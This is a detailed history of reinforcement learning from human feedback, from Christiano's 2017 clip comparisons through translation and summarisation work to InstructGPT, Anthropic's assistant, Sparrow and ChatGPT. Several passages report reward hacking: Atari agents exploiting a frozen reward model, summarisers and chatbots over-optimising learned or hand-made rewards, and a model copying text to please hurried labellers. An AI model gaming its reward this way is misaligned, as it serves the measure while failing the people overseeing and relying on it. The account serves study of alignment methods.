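Christiano and colleagues said they had borrowed most of their method from earlier work. They said they followed the basic approach of Akrour's group from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for preferences closely followed Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. Their use of uncertainty to choose questions resembles a 2014 method by Christian Daniel and others. They described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning.

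Christiano's group used a larger network and also changed how it collected comparisons. Akrour's group had asked people to compare whole runs, while Christiano's asked them to compare short clips. This let Christiano's group collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. Wilson's method used simulated experts and compared runs that began in the same state, which requires resetting the system. Christiano's clips could begin anywhere, and contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm could judge them. For an Atari game, 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing cost about $25, so using fewer labels would not have saved much.

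### Deep TAMER and learning to drive

Three months later, a group from the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Texas applied deep learning to the older approach of learning from live approval. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) still predicted the trainer's approval, as TAMER had, but replaced TAMER's weighted sum of features, which could not handle raw images, with neural networks. It first used screens from random play to train a network to compress two game screens into 100 numbers and reconstruct the screens from those numbers. It then froze this network's 76,035 weights and used human feedback to train only a small network on top, which has about 2,000 weights, judging by the layer sizes.

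The system also stored every signal and trained on it repeatedly, whereas TAMER had used each one once. The game was Atari Bowling, on which leading deep reinforcement learners scored 35 to 70 out of 270 even after days of training. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, so the system applied each signal to actions from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 signals. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine agents ended up bowling better than their trainers.

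Warnell and colleagues called Christiano's work similar to theirs, but objected that it needs a simulator running in the background and about 10 million steps of experience. Their own sessions lasted about 18,000 steps and ran on ordinary hardware. Christiano's team had made nearly the opposite objection to some earlier work on live feedback, including COACH. They argued that an agent that learns only while somebody is watching cannot learn games that need thousands of hours of practice. Bowling does not settle the dispute, because it has only four actions and shows the result of each ball within seconds, which suits an agent that plans only as far as the next approval.

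In July, between these two papers, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) presented a method for learning how people want a car to drive, in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. It too asks a person to compare two trajectories, but it constructs them by searching for the pair whose comparison would be most informative, rather than taking them from a learning agent's recent behaviour. As Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) restate the mathematics in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(\xi)=w\cdot\phi(\xi)$, where $\xi$ is a trajectory, and the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the weights $w$. Each answer lowers the probability of weights inconsistent with it. The algorithm looks for the question that would rule out as much as possible even if the person gave the less informative answer. Constructing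 each question this way is slow, so Bıyık and Sadigh generated questions in batches.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Warnell and colleagues | Sadigh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Comparisons of short clips | Live signals of approval or disapproval | Comparisons of constructed trajectories |
| Reward or approval model | Robots: two layers of 64 units. Atari: four convolutional layers of 16 filters, then 64 units | Frozen image network, then two layers of 16 units | Weighted sum of features |
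| Amount of feedback | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | About 1,000 signals in 15 minutes | A proof limits the rounds needed to converge |
| Tasks | Eight robot tasks, seven Atari games, three new behaviours | Atari Bowling | Simulated driving |

The three papers look concurrent. Christiano's paper does not cite Sadigh's, and a gap of one month is too short for either group to have copied the other's published work, though Christiano's paper does cite a theory of human–robot cooperation that Sadigh's co-author Anca Dragan had helped to write. Deep TAMER cites Christiano, but its method descends from TAMER, and Peter Stone worked on both. All three groups agreed that people's judgements could train complex behaviour, but only Christiano's combined comparisons with deep networks.

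### Rebuilding the system from outside

*Gathering human feedback* (2017) introduces RL-Teacher, a version of the system that OpenAI released on 3 August 2017, seven weeks after the paper. Its learning algorithms included PPO. OpenAI said the rest of the system was under 1,000 lines of code.

The system is harder to build than its small size suggests. Matthew Rahtz rebuilt it as a side project and described the experience in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He expected it to take three months, which he considered pessimistic, but it took about eight. He spent about $850 on computing and also used his university's machines for free. Getting the system to work on a toy problem, moving a dot to the middle of a square, took four times as long as writing the first version.

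He lost a couple of months to one fault. The game images went to both the policy and the reward model, and he had forgotten to normalise them (put the pixel values on a standard scale) for the reward model. The mistake was hard to spot because the reward model still predicted preferences accurately. He noticed only that training improved a great deal when he used the difference between successive frames, and eventually realised that subtracting frames removes the constant background. He overlooked another bug, in how parallel parts of the program ran, for several months because it only slowed the program slightly. On another occasion, he corrected a real error and training stopped working altogether. Settings that had solved the dot problem succeeded in only one run out of three, so he had to repeat every test several times.

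His reproduction was also partial. According to the notes to his code, *learning from human preferences*, he trained the dot and Pong agents on a program's answers, and used human comparisons only to teach the Enduro agent to stay level with other cars. He did not attempt the robots or the backflip, and he reached his three goals without the ensemble, the gradual reduction in questions or the allowance for random answers. He wondered whether the Enduro reward model was generalising at all, since the person ends up judging nearly every position a car can take.

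Rahtz could not have begun before June 2017, so the lag was at least eight months and at most about eighteen. Rahtz spent most of that time debugging, since the paper had described the method in detail. One person working part-time could evidently reproduce the method, and others then built on the result. Cody Wild reworked it in 2020 for researchers at UC Berkeley, and that version is Rahtz and Wild's *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

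### Later work on games and robots

The most direct sequel was *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, November 2018), which came from the same two laboratories and shared three of its six authors with the original. An agent that learns only from comparisons begins by acting at random and may never do anything worth preferring, so the team first trained the agent to imitate a human player, then improved it with up to 6,800 comparisons. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game of long exploration, comparisons alone achieved nothing, but the combination made progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. The agent beat pure imitation on seven of nine games, though in most of these experiments a program judged the comparisons instead of a person.

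Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because choosing questions by its members' disagreement worked no better than choosing at random, as Rahtz had found in his early experiments. To test what happens when feedback stops, they froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. On three games the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model overrated. When people kept giving feedback during training, they could mark such behaviour down as it appeared, and the researchers saw no lasting reward hacking. More human guidance did not always help, because annotators sometimes favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this trapped it in repetitive behaviour.

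PEBBLE, which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, reduced the human feedback needed in simulated robotics. Its agent first explores without human input, so the first clips people see are more varied. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards for all the agent's stored experience, so old experience remains useful. Ibarz and colleagues had done something similar in 2018, storing experience without rewards and computing them from the reward model.

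## Who first applied preference learning to language models?

In May 2018, translation researchers Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler published *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to people's choices between translations and used it to train a neural translation system. OpenAI published similar work on GPT-2, its general-purpose language model, sixteen months later. A translation system also writes text word by word, but it only translates, so who came first depends on whether it counts as a language model.

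### Machine translation

Translation suited learning from human ratings because a bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than write one, and Facebook was already asking its users to rate translations from one to five stars. In July 2017, a month after Christiano's paper, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested whether a system could learn from such ratings. Their abstract already contains the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback", but they simulated all the ratings used in training. They started with BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, scored here from 0 to 100, and distorted the scores to resemble human ratings. They did this by rounding the scores to a few levels, adding noise fitted to real evaluation data, or making the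 simulated rater harsh or generous.

The system translated a sentence and received one score for the whole translation. A second network predicted the score, and training raised the probability of the words in translations that scored above the prediction. Without noise in the scores, one pass over about 167,000 German sentences raised the average score by 2.8 points from 38.3, and a similar pass over Chinese raised it by 1.1 from 32.8. Noise as large as that of real raters cut these gains by about 30%. Nearly all the sentences had also appeared in the system's earlier training. Gains on unseen text were smaller, at 1.8 points for German and 0.9 for Chinese on a stricter version of BLEU.

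Nguyen's group did not need a reward model because a simulated rater can score every sentence. Kreutzer and colleagues tried to learn from real users instead, using 148,000 star ratings that shoppers had given to translated product titles. They failed, and suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

Kreutzer and colleagues therefore began their next study by measuring reliability. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen others chose between the same translations in pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two groups were about equally consistent, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices. Correcting for each rater's habits, such as never giving a 5, raised the figure for ratings to 0.28, but there is no similar correction for choices.

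They trained one reward model to predict the ratings and another to predict the choices, explicitly following Christiano and colleagues for the second. Each model then scored new translations during reinforcement learning. The ratings model raised BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1 and the choices model raised it to 27.8, while training directly on the 800 rated translations, without a reward model, raised it to 27.5. The gains were small, and people did not judge the final translations. The reward models also learned from 90,000 extra examples scored automatically against reference translations, so the gains cannot be credited to the human judgements alone. Still, this work built on the 2017 method eleven months later and extended it from games and robots to text.

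### Staying close to a fixed model

Jaques, Gu and colleagues, several of them at Google Brain, had worked out another part of RLHF in *Sequence Tutor* (2016) before Christiano's paper appeared. They maximized reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the original model, which is the RLHF objective apart from a scaling constant. Earlier researchers had used similar penalties to keep a policy close to its own previous version or to uniformly random choice. Jaques and her co-authors instead kept it close to a model already trained on data.

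They rewarded a melody generator for following rules of music theory, and a molecule generator for properties such as how drug-like its molecules were. Neither reward came from human preferences, though listeners rated the resulting melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original model's.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced rewards based on human reactions in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (July 2019). They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. They calculated rewards from how people responded, including the sentiment of their messages, how much they typed and how often they wrote "ha". They also added a reward for asking questions, then trained new chatbots offline on these conversations.

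Without the KL penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and filled each reply to the maximum length, often with nonsense. With the penalty, it wrote plausible and notably cheerful sentences. The chatbots trained with the penalty averaged 14.0 to 14.7 on the sum of five seven-point ratings, compared with 11.9 for the same learning method without it. They drew warmer reactions from users than the model they had started from, but did not score higher for quality. The researchers suspected that their rewards left out much of what makes a conversation good.

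Jaques and colleagues also trained a chatbot on users' explicit up and down votes. It was rated 13.0, compared with 15.4 for a chatbot rewarded for users' sentiment. Few users had voted. They concluded that asking people to press buttons, as Christiano's team had done, does not scale. OpenAI instead paid contractors to choose among outputs.

### Two papers in September 2019

Two groups then published papers within about two weeks of each other on learning to summarise from human judgements. The first paper, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), came from TU Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University. Summarisation researchers usually rewarded their systems with ROUGE, which counts how many word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. Böhm's group found that ROUGE was poor at distinguishing good and bad summaries of the same article.

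Böhm's group reused a public set of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, each rated by five crowd workers. Their reward model used BERT, a language model from Google, to encode the article and the summary, with a small trained network on top. They tried predicting the ratings directly and also converting them into pairs for a Bradley–Terry loss. Training on pairs worked slightly better. Its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.49 for direct prediction and 0.26 to 0.29 for versions of ROUGE. Kreutzer's group had found the reverse, but their ratings and choices came from different people. Böhm's group used the same judgements for both methods, so their comparison tests the loss and gives little evidence about whether to ask people for ratings or choices.

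Böhm and colleagues used the reward model to train two summarisers. One selected sentences from an article, and five readers gave its summaries of 30 articles an average of 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 for the better of two rival systems. The other selected sentences and then rephrased them. On 15 of 20 articles, it beat the same system trained on ROUGE. But reinforcement learning affected only the selection of sentences, and the rephrasing stage still made factual errors. In one summary, it credited the boxer Mayweather with a promise to be on time that his opponent, Pacquiao, had made.

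The OpenAI team fine-tuned the language model itself. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Contractors hired through the company Scale AI saw four pieces of text at a time and picked the best. The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new output layer, and minimised

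$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

where $y_b$ is the text the contractor picked. With two options instead of four, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. If one text scores 1 point more than three others that are tied, the model gives it a 48% chance of being picked.

The team then used PPO to train GPT-2 to raise this reward, with a KL penalty that they credited to both of Jaques's papers. On some tasks they adjusted the penalty's coefficient, β, by up to 2% at each update to hold the divergence at a chosen level. Without the penalty, the model wrote strings of repeated words. The paper also gives an exact formula for the best policy under the penalty, and this formula later became the basis of DPO.

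Style was easy to teach, taking only 5,000 comparisons. Contractors then preferred the trained model's story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was happy text and 86% when it was vivid description. Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons, and the model learned mostly to copy. It lifted whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Contractors preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the model's summaries.

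The instructions told contractors to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 of the model's news summaries accurate, compared with 19 of 30 for a model trained on human-written summaries. Contractors in a hurry could also check only for copying. When choosing among four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the contractors less than half the time. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledged that the models had matched the labellers' preferences, which sometimes differed from the researchers' own.

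A stranger failure came from a programming error that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model was rewarded for bad text but still wrote fluent English. Contractors had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

Böhm's paper is dated 3 September 2019. OpenAI announced its work 16 days later, on 19 September, which was too soon to have collected 60,000 comparisons and run the experiments in between. Böhm's paper cites neither Ziegler's nor Christiano's. Ziegler and colleagues call Böhm's paper "concurrent work", but they do so in the revised version of their paper, which does not show what they knew in September.

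The two papers are better described as concurrent than independent, because both cite Kreutzer's 2018 study. Christiano's way of learning from comparisons may therefore have reached Darmstadt indirectly. There was also a more local route, since three of Böhm's co-authors had published a summarisation system in 2018 that combined preference learning with reinforcement learning. They called it APRIL, the name Akrour's group had used in 2012. Fürnkranz had also been at the same university when he worked on preferences in 2011.

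### Summarising Reddit posts

OpenAI next tried to solve the labelling problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues posted on 2 September 2020. Six of its nine authors had worked on the 2019 paper. The team used the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, which contains about 3 million Reddit posts, each summarized by the person who wrote it. They kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

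In 2019 the team had collected comparisons continuously while the model trained, which made poor labelling hard to catch in time. They now sent comparisons to labellers in large batches, trained the labellers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, which was 73%. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons.

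The models were smaller versions of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The team trained them in the same three stages as InstructGPT, starting with imitation of the Reddit summaries. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the original posters' 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than both, partly because it wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, labellers preferred its summaries about 65% of the time. It also summarised news articles nearly as well as a model trained on them.

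The comparison with imitation is not quite fair, as Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge. Labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and the team could not put the same effort into collecting better summaries to imitate. Some of the advantage may therefore come from careful human work rather than from preference training. In November 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* objected that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the pairwise signal in this line of work. That is too strong, since OpenAI had published its agreement rates, though it did not repeat Kreutzer's test of comparisons against ratings.

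The team also measured the effect of optimising a policy too strongly for a learned reward. They trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with a weaker KL penalty each time, and asked labellers to judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted further improvement but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same problem in Atari games. When the team optimised ROUGE, a fixed formula, instead of the learned reward, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

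### Which ingredients each group had

| | Source of the reward | Learned reward model | KL penalty to a fixed model | What reinforcement learning trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated ratings | No | No | Translation model |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | Human ratings and comparisons | Yes | No | Translation model |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2016 | Hand-written rules | No | Yes | Melody and molecule generators |
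| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Users' reactions in conversation | No | Yes | Dialogue model |
| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | Human ratings, converted to pairs | Yes | No | Sentence selector |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Human comparisons | Yes | Yes | GPT-2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Human comparisons | Yes | Yes | Smaller versions of GPT-3 |

Of these groups, only OpenAI combined a reward model trained on human judgements with a KL penalty, and only OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to a large general-purpose language model. Kreutzer's group had recognised the problem that the penalty solves. They feared their system would produce translations unlike any the reward model had seen, so they sampled conservatively to keep it to its more probable outputs. Jaques's group used a KL penalty but designed the reward by hand.

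OpenAI's 2019 method therefore came mostly from earlier work. Three of its authors had worked on the 2017 paper, and the KL penalty came from Jaques, whose dialogue paper was less than three months old. OpenAI's scale was harder to copy. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a detailed outside reproduction of the summarisation work, appeared three and a half years after the original.

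## Did OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind arrive at RLHF assistants separately?

Between December 2021 and September 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each used human comparisons to train an assistant, a language model that answers questions or carries out requests. All three built on the 2017 paper and OpenAI's later work with summaries, so they did not discover the method separately. Several people who wrote those papers had also since changed employers. The three laboratories did work in parallel on turning the method into an assistant, and each made different choices.

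### From summaries to assistants

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published first, on 1 December of that year. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) set the goal of an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless, but they had not yet used reinforcement learning to train one. Their simplest method was to put 14 invented conversations before the user's message, so that the model continued in the same manner. They then trained the model to give the same word probabilities without this prompt, a method they called context distillation. They also trained reward models with up to 52 billion parameters on existing data. Learning from comparisons worked better than imitation when answers could be ranked from better to worse, as summaries can, but it made little difference when answers were simply right or wrong,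 as with code that passes or fails its tests.

Sixteen days later, OpenAI researchers posted *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which described a working question-answering system. It gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser to search, follow links and quote passages. The model attached the quotations to its answer so that a labeller could check a claim without researching it from scratch. Contractors supplied about 6,000 demonstrations of browsing and 21,500 comparisons of answers. In the best version, a 175-billion-parameter model trained by imitation wrote 64 answers to each question and a reward model picked one. People preferred these answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time, and to the most upvoted answer on Reddit 69% of the time. The team also tried PPO, but left it out of the final system because it added little once the reward model was choosing among many answers.

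InstructGPT followed on 27 January 2022, with the full paper on 4 March. It had to handle whatever customers typed into OpenAI's test page, and more than half of that was requests to write or brainstorm something. Training on these requests made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by adding a term to the RLHF objective:

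$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The new term, on the right and weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the policy for still giving high probability to passages $z$ from $D$, GPT-3's original training text. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), adding the term worked better than strengthening the KL penalty. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt contained good examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

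DeepMind's GopherCite, posted on 21 March, closely resembles WebGPT. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, also trained a model to answer questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and to quote web pages as evidence. But they sent each question to Google instead of teaching the model to browse. They prompted DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model to write thousands of answers, then trained it to imitate those that raters approved, instead of using human demonstrations. For reinforcement learning, they added a KL penalty to A2C, the algorithm that Christiano's team had used for Atari games.

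Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of the Reddit questions. A supported answer can still be false, because the quotation may come from a page about a fictional world. GopherCite showed no improvement on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### Weekly retraining and written rules

Anthropic's RLHF assistant appeared on 12 April. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) began reinforcement learning from the context-distilled model, without first training it to imitate human-written answers. Crowdworkers chatted with the assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in conversations where they tried to provoke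 the model. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of conversation did much worse than chance on the other, so the team trained on both.

The team collected about 162,000 comparisons, several times as many as WebGPT or GopherCite used. The last 22,000 came from an online phase of about five weeks, in which the team retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week and gave the new policy to the crowdworkers. This let them compare better replies than the original model would have written. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from this phase. They had probably improved at the task over the project, but online collection also did better in a controlled experiment with datasets of equal size.

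Anthropic gave up some consistency to collect more comparisons. Its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, whereas OpenAI's researchers had agreed with their summary labellers on 77%. Bai and colleagues also disagreed with OpenAI about the alignment tax. Their small models did worse on standard tests after RLHF, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters mostly improved, without any original training text mixed in. The two groups' results conflict even on the same test, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a passage. RLHF made OpenAI's model worse at it but Anthropic's larger models better. The groups differed in their data, starting models and training, so the cause can't be identified from the published results.

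Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful, but DeepMind wrote rules for Sparrow, which it announced on 22 September 2022 in *Building safer dialogue agents*. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the 23 rules, which include not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. A rater saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then recorded whether it had. The team used 14,576 of these dialogues to train a second reward model, which estimates whether a reply breaks a given rule. The policy's reward combined the preference score with the average rule score, minus a small penalty for length and a large one for bad formatting.

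People trying to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in only 8% of conversations. Training on preferences alone had made the model more likable but more likely to break rules, much like the conflict Anthropic had found between helpfulness and harmlessness. The rules led to little or no improvement on stereotypes, insults and medical advice, partly because DeepMind had limited how much upsetting material it asked raters to produce. Anthropic later made written principles central to Constitutional AI, in which a model does the judging.

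ChatGPT, released on 30 November, added little to the method. OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT the way it had trained InstructGPT, but on conversations instead of single requests. Trainers wrote both sides of sample dialogues, with suggestions from a model. They also ranked alternative replies in conversations they had held with the chatbot. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model with PPO and repeated the process several times. It did not give the model's size or the number of labels.

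| System | Paper posted | Human judgements | Largest model | Training after imitation or prompting | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (OpenAI) | 17 December 2021 | 21,500 comparisons | 175 billion | Best of 64 answers; PPO tried | Preferred to human demonstrators 56% of the time |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 4 March 2022 | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 175 billion | PPO with original training text mixed in | Preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time |
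| GopherCite (DeepMind) | 21 March 2022 | 33,242 rated pairs | 280 billion | A2C, best of up to 64 answers | 80% of factual answers plausible and supported |
| Anthropic's assistant | 12 April 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | 52 billion | PPO, with weekly online data | Preferred to professional writers about 57% of the time |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | 28 September 2022 | About 50,000 new comparisons and 14,576 adversarial dialogues | 70 billion | A2C with rules, best of 8 answers | Broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations |

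The results in the last column can't be ranked because each team chose its own questions, raters and opponents. GopherCite, for example, had a win rate of only 42.9% against Reddit answers, but Menick and colleagues had kept only Reddit answers that linked to a source, which tend to be better than average.

Google had the need, the models and the raters for RLHF, and could read the same papers, but it trained its own chat model without reinforcement learning. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes the model, was posted a week before OpenAI announced InstructGPT. As Bai and colleagues explain, Google's raters judged each reply on its own instead of comparing two, and the model learned from these ratings by supervised training. It learned both to write replies and to classify them, so it could produce several candidates and choose the best. Google's raters also labelled violations of individual safety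 rules, as DeepMind's did later.

### Shared papers and shared staff

The teams cited the same earlier work. Nakano and colleagues took their reward model and their use of PPO from OpenAI's summarisation work, and Ouyang and colleagues said they followed the 2019 and 2020 papers. Askell and colleagues cited the 2017 paper and the summarisation work as the precedents for Anthropic's planned work. At DeepMind, Menick and colleagues credited all three papers. They also noted that people had been developing the approach for over a decade, and cited Akrour's 2011 paper among others.

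The author lists show how closely the laboratories were connected:

| Researcher | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, at OpenAI | Both Anthropic papers |
| Tom Brown | 2017 and 2019 papers, at OpenAI | Both Anthropic papers |
| Paul Christiano | 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, at OpenAI | InstructGPT, then the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit |
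| Geoffrey Irving | 2019 paper, at OpenAI | GopherCite and Sparrow, at DeepMind |
| Jan Leike | 2017 paper, at DeepMind | Co-led InstructGPT, at OpenAI |
| Jacob Menick | First author on GopherCite, at DeepMind | Credited on ChatGPT, at OpenAI |

By March 2022, none of the three OpenAI researchers who co-wrote the 2017 paper still worked there, and one of their former DeepMind co-authors was leading OpenAI's effort. Irving, who had worked on OpenAI's first attempt to train GPT-2 on human preferences, had moved to DeepMind, where he was one of three people who supervised Sparrow. Author lists show where people worked and on what, but not what they taught their new colleagues. Even so, nobody at Anthropic or DeepMind had to reconstruct RLHF from the published descriptions alone, as Matthew Rahtz had done with the 2017 system.

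The method itself was therefore derived from earlier work in every case. The first assistants are better described as concurrent. Anthropic's came eleven weeks after OpenAI announced InstructGPT, but in December 2021 Askell and colleagues had already shown the chat window they used to collect comparisons, so the project was under way before the announcement. Menick and colleagues called WebGPT "partly concurrent" with GopherCite. The two were three months apart, and DeepMind's team would have struggled to fit its six rounds of collecting ratings and retraining into that time.

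Sparrow came later and drew more on its rivals' work. Glaese and colleagues took Anthropic's three-part goal from Askell's paper, as Ouyang and colleagues had done for InstructGPT. Glaese's team replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. They described their reinforcement learning as similar to Bai's and listed their additions, including rules, web search and practice conversations in which the model played both sides. They also thanked Deep Ganguli, an author of both Anthropic papers, for comments on the draft.

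### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano had worked on RLHF to make AI safer, but some people concerned about AI risk came to believe that it had mainly made AI more profitable. In January 2023 he published a defence of the research, arguing that RLHF had not yet made much commercial difference because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but argued that the more useful it became, the more certain it was that someone else would have developed it.

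A critic replied that ChatGPT had just shown the opposite. The critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that its success had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. GPT-3 had been available for about two and a half years by then (the critic said one and a half), and the critic knew of no capabilities-focused lab apart from Anthropic that had built its own RLHF pipeline.

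That last claim is wrong as stated. GopherCite had a supervised stage, a reward model and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty eight months before ChatGPT came out, and Sparrow was a full conversational assistant. But DeepMind had no product. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Irving described Sparrow as a research proof of concept that was not ready for release. One could also object that Sparrow's developers were interested in safety, so their work doesn't show what a purely commercial team would have done.

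The critic also suggested a stricter test: whether any RLHF team had appeared that did not come out of Christiano's organisations. DeepMind does not qualify, since it co-wrote the 2017 paper with him and later hired Irving, his co-author from 2019. Anthropic does not qualify for similar reasons, and Google's LaMDA team did not use reinforcement learning. Among these laboratories, every RLHF assistant of 2021 and 2022 had a personal link to the original group.

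The lack of an independent version is weak evidence of what would have happened without the 2017 paper, because other groups had no reason to reinvent a published method. Others had also devised some of the parts before Christiano's paper appeared. Akrour's group had learned scores from comparisons in 2011, and Jaques and her colleagues had devised the KL penalty. Someone would probably have combined these with a large language model eventually. Christiano did not claim that this made his work irrelevant, since doing something sooner can matter a great deal. It is unclear how much later it would have happened, but LaMDA suggests that a well-equipped company was not about to do it in early 2022.

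### How much did RLHF contribute to ChatGPT?

GPT-3 and ChatGPT differed in more than RLHF. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a newer model from its GPT-3.5 series, trained it on newly written conversations, and offered it free through a chat interface. Some participants in the dispute thought the interface mattered most. Christiano thought the stronger underlying model mattered more, and expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

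Christiano pointed to two models that OpenAI already sold. Text-davinci-002 was trained by imitation, including of its own most highly rated outputs, while text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, was trained with PPO. He had seen head-to-head comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. Another participant had found the older model poor at dialogue and noticed the improvement in ChatGPT on its first day. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the data between the two versions.

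In OpenAI's own experiments, labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of an equally large model trained only on demonstrations 73.4% of the time, a gap of about one point on the Bradley–Terry scale. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation works nearly as well as learning from preferences. But InstructGPT had more training data, since it learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts as well as demonstrations for 13,000. More or better demonstrations might have closed part of the gap.

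Human comparisons clearly helped in both WebGPT and GopherCite, but the developers could get most of the benefit without reinforcement learning, by generating many answers and using a reward model to pick one. People preferred WebGPT's answers after PPO to those of the imitation model 58% of the time. When the reward model was instead used to pick from 64 of the imitation model's answers, the figure was 68%. On GopherCite's factual questions, reinforcement learning raised the share of good answers from 50% to 61% when the model answered once. When a reward model was used to pick from 64 answers, the share was 80% without reinforcement learning and 75% with it, a difference within the margin of error.

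However, writing 64 answers to every question takes a lot of computation. Glaese and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs a lot of computation during training but adds none each time someone uses the model. This matters much more for a free service that the bank UBS estimated had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch than for an experiment with a few hundred questions.

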